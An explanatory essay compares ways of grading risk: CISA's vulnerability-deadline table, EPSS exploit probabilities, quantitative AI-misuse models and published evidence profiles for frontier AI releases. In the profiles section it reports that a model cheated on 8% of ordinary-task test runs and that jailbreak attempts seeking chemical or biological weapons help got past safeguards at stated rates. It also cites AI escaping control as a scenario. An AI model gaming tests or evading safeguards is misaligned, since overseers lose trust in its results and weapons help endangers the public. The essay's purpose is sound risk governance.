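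The US government now uses a table of this kind to set patch deadlines. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding order issued to federal civilian agencies on 10 June, replaced two earlier orders. The first gave agencies 15 days to fix flaws on internet-facing systems with Critical CVSS scores and 30 days to fix those with High scores. The second covered flaws that attackers were known to use and, according to the security company Tenable, set deadlines by the year of the flaw.

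The new deadlines depend on four questions. Can untrusted people reach the system over a public network? Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited? Can attackers reliably automate the attack? Does a successful attack give them total or partial control? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations of answers.

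| | Manual attack, partial control | Manual attack, total control | Automated attack, partial control | Automated attack, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in catalogue, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in catalogue, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In catalogue, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| In catalogue, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |

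"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the system. "Check" means the agency must also look for signs that someone has already broken in.

The flaw that scored 9.8 under CVSS version 3.1, which anyone online can exploit at will for total control, can have different deadlines with the same base score. If attackers can automate the attack and the flaw is not yet in the catalogue, the agency has 3 days when the flaw is on a public website and 60 days when it is on an internal server that outsiders can't reach. Once CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue, the deadline for the internal server drops to 3 days, and the agency must also check for intruders.

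An agency can also lengthen its deadline by taking the system off the internet, as the law blog Inside Privacy points out. For the public website, the deadline would go from 3 days to 60. Disconnecting the website makes it harder to attack, so although this resembles gaming a boundary, it differs from repeating a test until a model scores lower, which doesn't change the model.

No sum of scores could reproduce this table. On an internal system, a catalogued flaw that takes manual work and gives partial control is more urgent than an uncatalogued one that attackers could automate for total control, at 14 days against 60. On a public system the order reverses, at 14 days against 3. A scheme that gave each answer a fixed number of points would add the same points for exposure to both flaws, so it could never reverse their order. Multiplying fixed weights has the same limitation. CISA's ordering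 is debatable, but critics can see which row they disagree with and argue about that row alone.

The method works best with few questions. Experts can discuss 16 rows one by one, but every extra yes-or-no question doubles the number of rows, and eight questions would need 256. CISA kept the table small partly by leaving out any question about how much the system matters, so a server that processes pension payments gets the same deadline as one that displays a canteen menu.

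AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals, reports that CISA found only 1% of agencies' flaws need fixing within three days and more than 60% can be deferred. This greatly reduces agencies' work, but its safety depends on how often attackers use the deferred flaws. Nobody has results yet, because the order gave agencies 180 days to comply, until 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its matching rules.

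The table also depends on accurate answers. CISA says it publishes answers to three of the questions for every flaw with a public identifier, catalogued or not. VulnCheck, which sells data on flaws, counts answers for only 45.8% of them, so agencies would have to judge the rest themselves, which leads to disagreements between raters. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that the order does not address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch.

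An AI developer could write a similar table for releases. Two rows might cover models with a high knowledge score and a low trial score, like the one that scored 4 on a knowledge test, 1 in an uplift trial and 2 in expert red-teaming. One row might require a second trial before release if elicitation was weak, and the other might allow release with extra monitoring if it was strong. The developer would have to defend both rows before it knew which model they would apply to.

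### Probability estimates

Probabilities avoid range compression because they show the size of each risk. For each published security flaw, FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates daily the probability that attackers will exploit it somewhere in the world within the next 30 days. EPSS uses a machine-learning model trained on records of past attacks, along with information such as whether working attack code is public and who makes the product.

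FIRST's comparison for October 2023, the source of the earlier figures on CVSS, also tested EPSS.

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Exploited, of those fixed | Share of all exploited flaws that the rule catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix if CVSS is 7.0 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 (4%) | 82% |
| Fix if EPSS is 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 (65%) | 63% |

A company using the EPSS rule would fix about 1.5 flaws for each one that attackers used, compared with 25 under the CVSS rule. It would also miss twice as many exploited flaws, 1,417 against 686. A company that can't accept so many misses can lower the cut-off and fix more flaws. The comparison counts only detected attacks, so a flaw that attackers used without being noticed counts as unexploited.

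EPSS estimates are easy to over-interpret because they give the chance that attackers will use a flaw somewhere in the world, not against a particular organization. A hospital therefore can't calculate its expected loss by multiplying a 40% estimate by the loss it would suffer in an attack. EPSS also doesn't estimate damage.

FIRST can check these forecasts because attackers exploit thousands of flaws a month. For AI misuse, researchers have to build an estimate from parts. Barrett, Murray and colleagues did this for nine kinds of cyber attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts supplied estimates for AI systems with given scores on two hacking benchmarks, and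 language models playing the part of experts supplied more. The researchers then ran simulations that repeatedly drew values from these estimates, which gave a range of outcomes instead of one figure. The estimates suggested that AI makes attacks faster, more effective and able to reach more targets.

The basic calculation is

expected yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

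Suppose 100 groups each attack 10 times a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success. Together they cause $50 million of damage a year. If a new model raises these figures to 120 groups, 15 attacks and 7%, with the same damage per success, the total becomes $126 million. No single factor rises by more than 50%, but total damage rises to about 2.5 times its earlier level, which someone rating each factor separately could easily miss.

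Errors also multiply. Suppose experts are 90% sure that each of the three changed figures is between half and double its central value. If their errors are independent, the 90% range for the total is about $38 million to $420 million. If one mistaken belief, such as too much faith in AI, pushes all three figures the same way, the range is about $16 million to $1 billion. The simulation can't show which case applies. Because language models can share mistakes, adding more of them may narrow the range without improving the estimate.

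For biological weapons, estimates depend even more on opinion. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the median expert expected the risk to fall to 0.4%.

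These answers give policymakers an estimate of how much particular measures would help, which a severity level can't. Nobody can check the 1.5%, but researchers could check the forecast of when AI would reach the virologists' level. Most of the experts expected this after 2030, but tests for the same study indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in 2025. That error is a reason to treat the experts' other answers as rough, though people who misjudge the pace of AI may still be right about epidemics.

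Caputo and colleagues recommend probabilities where the data can support them, and they consider cyber attacks a promising case. Companies already report many incidents, which provides a baseline, and AI will probably break into weakly defended systems before it can break into well-defended ones, so minor harms should give researchers data before major ones occur. Where the error bars are too wide, Caputo and colleagues would use scenarios. The full scenario, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, would define the top tier, and partial versions would define the lower ones. They would use capability levels only where scenarios don't work either.

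### Published profiles

A developer can also keep the level and publish the findings next to it. The example below uses invented details to show how it might report the 4-1-2 model.

| Evidence | Score | Plausible range | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | 4 | 3 to 4 | Some questions had appeared online |
| Uplift trial | 1 | 1 to 3 | Nine people per group, with little practice in using the model |
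| Expert red-teaming | 2 | 2 to 3 | Two experts, one week |
| **Overall level** | **4, not ruled out** | 3 to 4 | Highest score taken; three reviewers chose 4, and two chose 2 because they trusted the trial more |

Anyone who disagrees with taking the highest score can use another rule, such as the median, which is 2 for the reported scores and could be anywhere from 2 to 3 within the ranges. The profile also shows that the next step is to repeat the trial with more people and better training.

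The ranges are judgements, and a developer could make them too narrow. Publishing some details, such as how the red team succeeded, might also help an attacker, but the size of the trial, the reviewers' votes and the rule for combining scores are safe to publish.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, lists each result separately in its 78 public model reports. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, attacks seeking help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of getting past the safeguards in one attempt, and those seeking help with biological weapons had a 6.2% chance. The model also cheated in 8.0% of runs on a test of ordinary tasks. The chemical weapons figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4%.

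Readers still have to interpret a good profile. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 44% of the time with a 5.7% success rate per attempt, and about 13% of the time with a 1.4% rate. Someone who read both per-attempt rates as "over 90% safe" would miss that difference. Gray Swan's results also come from a single tester, so they can't show whether reviewers disagree. METR's dissent over Claude Opus 4.6 is public, but readers have to find it in a separate document.

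The evidence suggests that profiles do little to change what most people do. FIRST has long required anyone who publishes a CVSS score to include the answers behind it, but many organisations still act on the score alone. Profiles are more likely to help the few readers who check a developer's reasoning, such as auditors, rival laboratories and journalists. Those readers need the profile to correct a misleading level for everyone else.

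### Tiers set outside the companies

Somebody still has to set common definitions before one company's levels can be compared with another's. Caputo and colleagues argue that the public has an interest in these definitions because it bears the combined risk from all companies. They report on a workshop in Oxford in June 2025, where participants discussed a "gold standard" under which developers would classify a system several times, starting before training. Developers would test what the model can do, and government institutes would supply information about who might misuse it, because companies are badly placed to know this.

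A US proposal from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would go further and give the job to the government. It calls for a common hazard scale for weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards for each within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards. The proposal names no author, so readers can't tell whether its backers would gain from it.

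The proposal is modeled on two existing systems that work very differently. The Department of Energy puts nuclear facilities into hazard categories mainly by how much radioactive material they hold. If a facility holds several materials, assessors divide the amount of each by its threshold and add the results. A facility with 60% of the threshold amount for one material and 50% of the threshold amount for another totals 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1. This avoids the weakness of AI frameworks that clear each domain separately and ignore several near misses. But the method works because all the thresholds derive from radiation dose, and there is no equivalent unit for adding a model's biological and cyber abilities.

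Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4 and describe sets of laboratory precautions. Experts judge which level a piece of work needs by considering how the microbe spreads, how ill it makes people and what the laboratory plans to do with it. Growing the virus that causes COVID-19 calls for level 3, for example, while routine testing of patients' samples needs only level 2. This approach is closer to what AI regulators could manage today. The improvement would be that regulators made the judgements instead of companies, though the judgements would be of the same kind.

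Six months also looks too short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, says that methods for the most important evaluations, measures of loss of control and a body of certified assessors do not exist yet and will probably take several years to build. Officials could publish definitions within six months, but two assessors might then apply them differently. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a UK parliamentary report, puts defining the harms and acceptable risks first in its list of gaps in AI regulation, ahead of any new legal power.

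Another alternative is to sort systems by who may use them. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a learning tier with open access, an exploration tier for registered users, and a frontier tier for vetted organisations only. An independent body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where it works, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of these ratings would decide the tier, so a developer could not get a powerful model into the learning tier by calling it educational.

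Taking the highest rating requires no arithmetic, but it usually rewards developers for leaving out tests. Toh and Jain have a good answer. Until the developer supplies evidence that a system is safe, the system gets the narrowest access its tier allows or goes up a tier, so leaving out a test no longer helps the developer.

Their rule is less convincing for weak systems used in high-stakes settings. It would put any system offered for operational use in aviation or financial markets in the frontier tier, so a small model that sorts an airline's maintenance notes could face the same restrictions as the most capable model in the world. The high stakes are a reason to test the small model carefully, but keeping its weights secret would protect nobody, because an equally good model offered for some other purpose might be free to download.

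### Compression and false precision

A sceptic could point out that the final decision discards all this detail. A developer either releases a model or holds it back, and a yes or no contains even less information than a four-level scale. CISA's table similarly reduces 16 combinations to five actions.

A developer deciding whether to release a model, a bank deciding how fast to repair its systems and a government deciding whom to warn need different summaries of the same evidence. If the developer publishes only "High", it has chosen one summary for all of them, and the bank and the government can't recover the details they need. If it publishes the full profile of evidence instead, each of them can still reduce it to a level.

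The warning about false precision is harder to answer. "A 1.5% yearly risk" sounds like a measurement, so readers may trust it more than "High" even if both rest on the same guesses. Publishing a range helps only if it reflects the full uncertainty, and the range for AI-assisted cyber attacks in the example above grew from elevenfold to 64-fold when the experts' errors were no longer independent. For harms such as loss of control, where estimates may be off by several factors of ten, describing a scenario is probably less misleading than giving any number.

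A rough estimate can still be good enough for a particular decision. In the earlier example, precautionary safeguards were worth adding if the chance that the model had crossed the threshold was above 1%. If reviewers' estimates range from 2% to 40%, the reviewers disagree widely but should all favor adding the safeguards. If the estimates range from 0.1% to 5%, the reviewers disagree about what to do, and an average of 1.5% would hide that more testing could change the decision.
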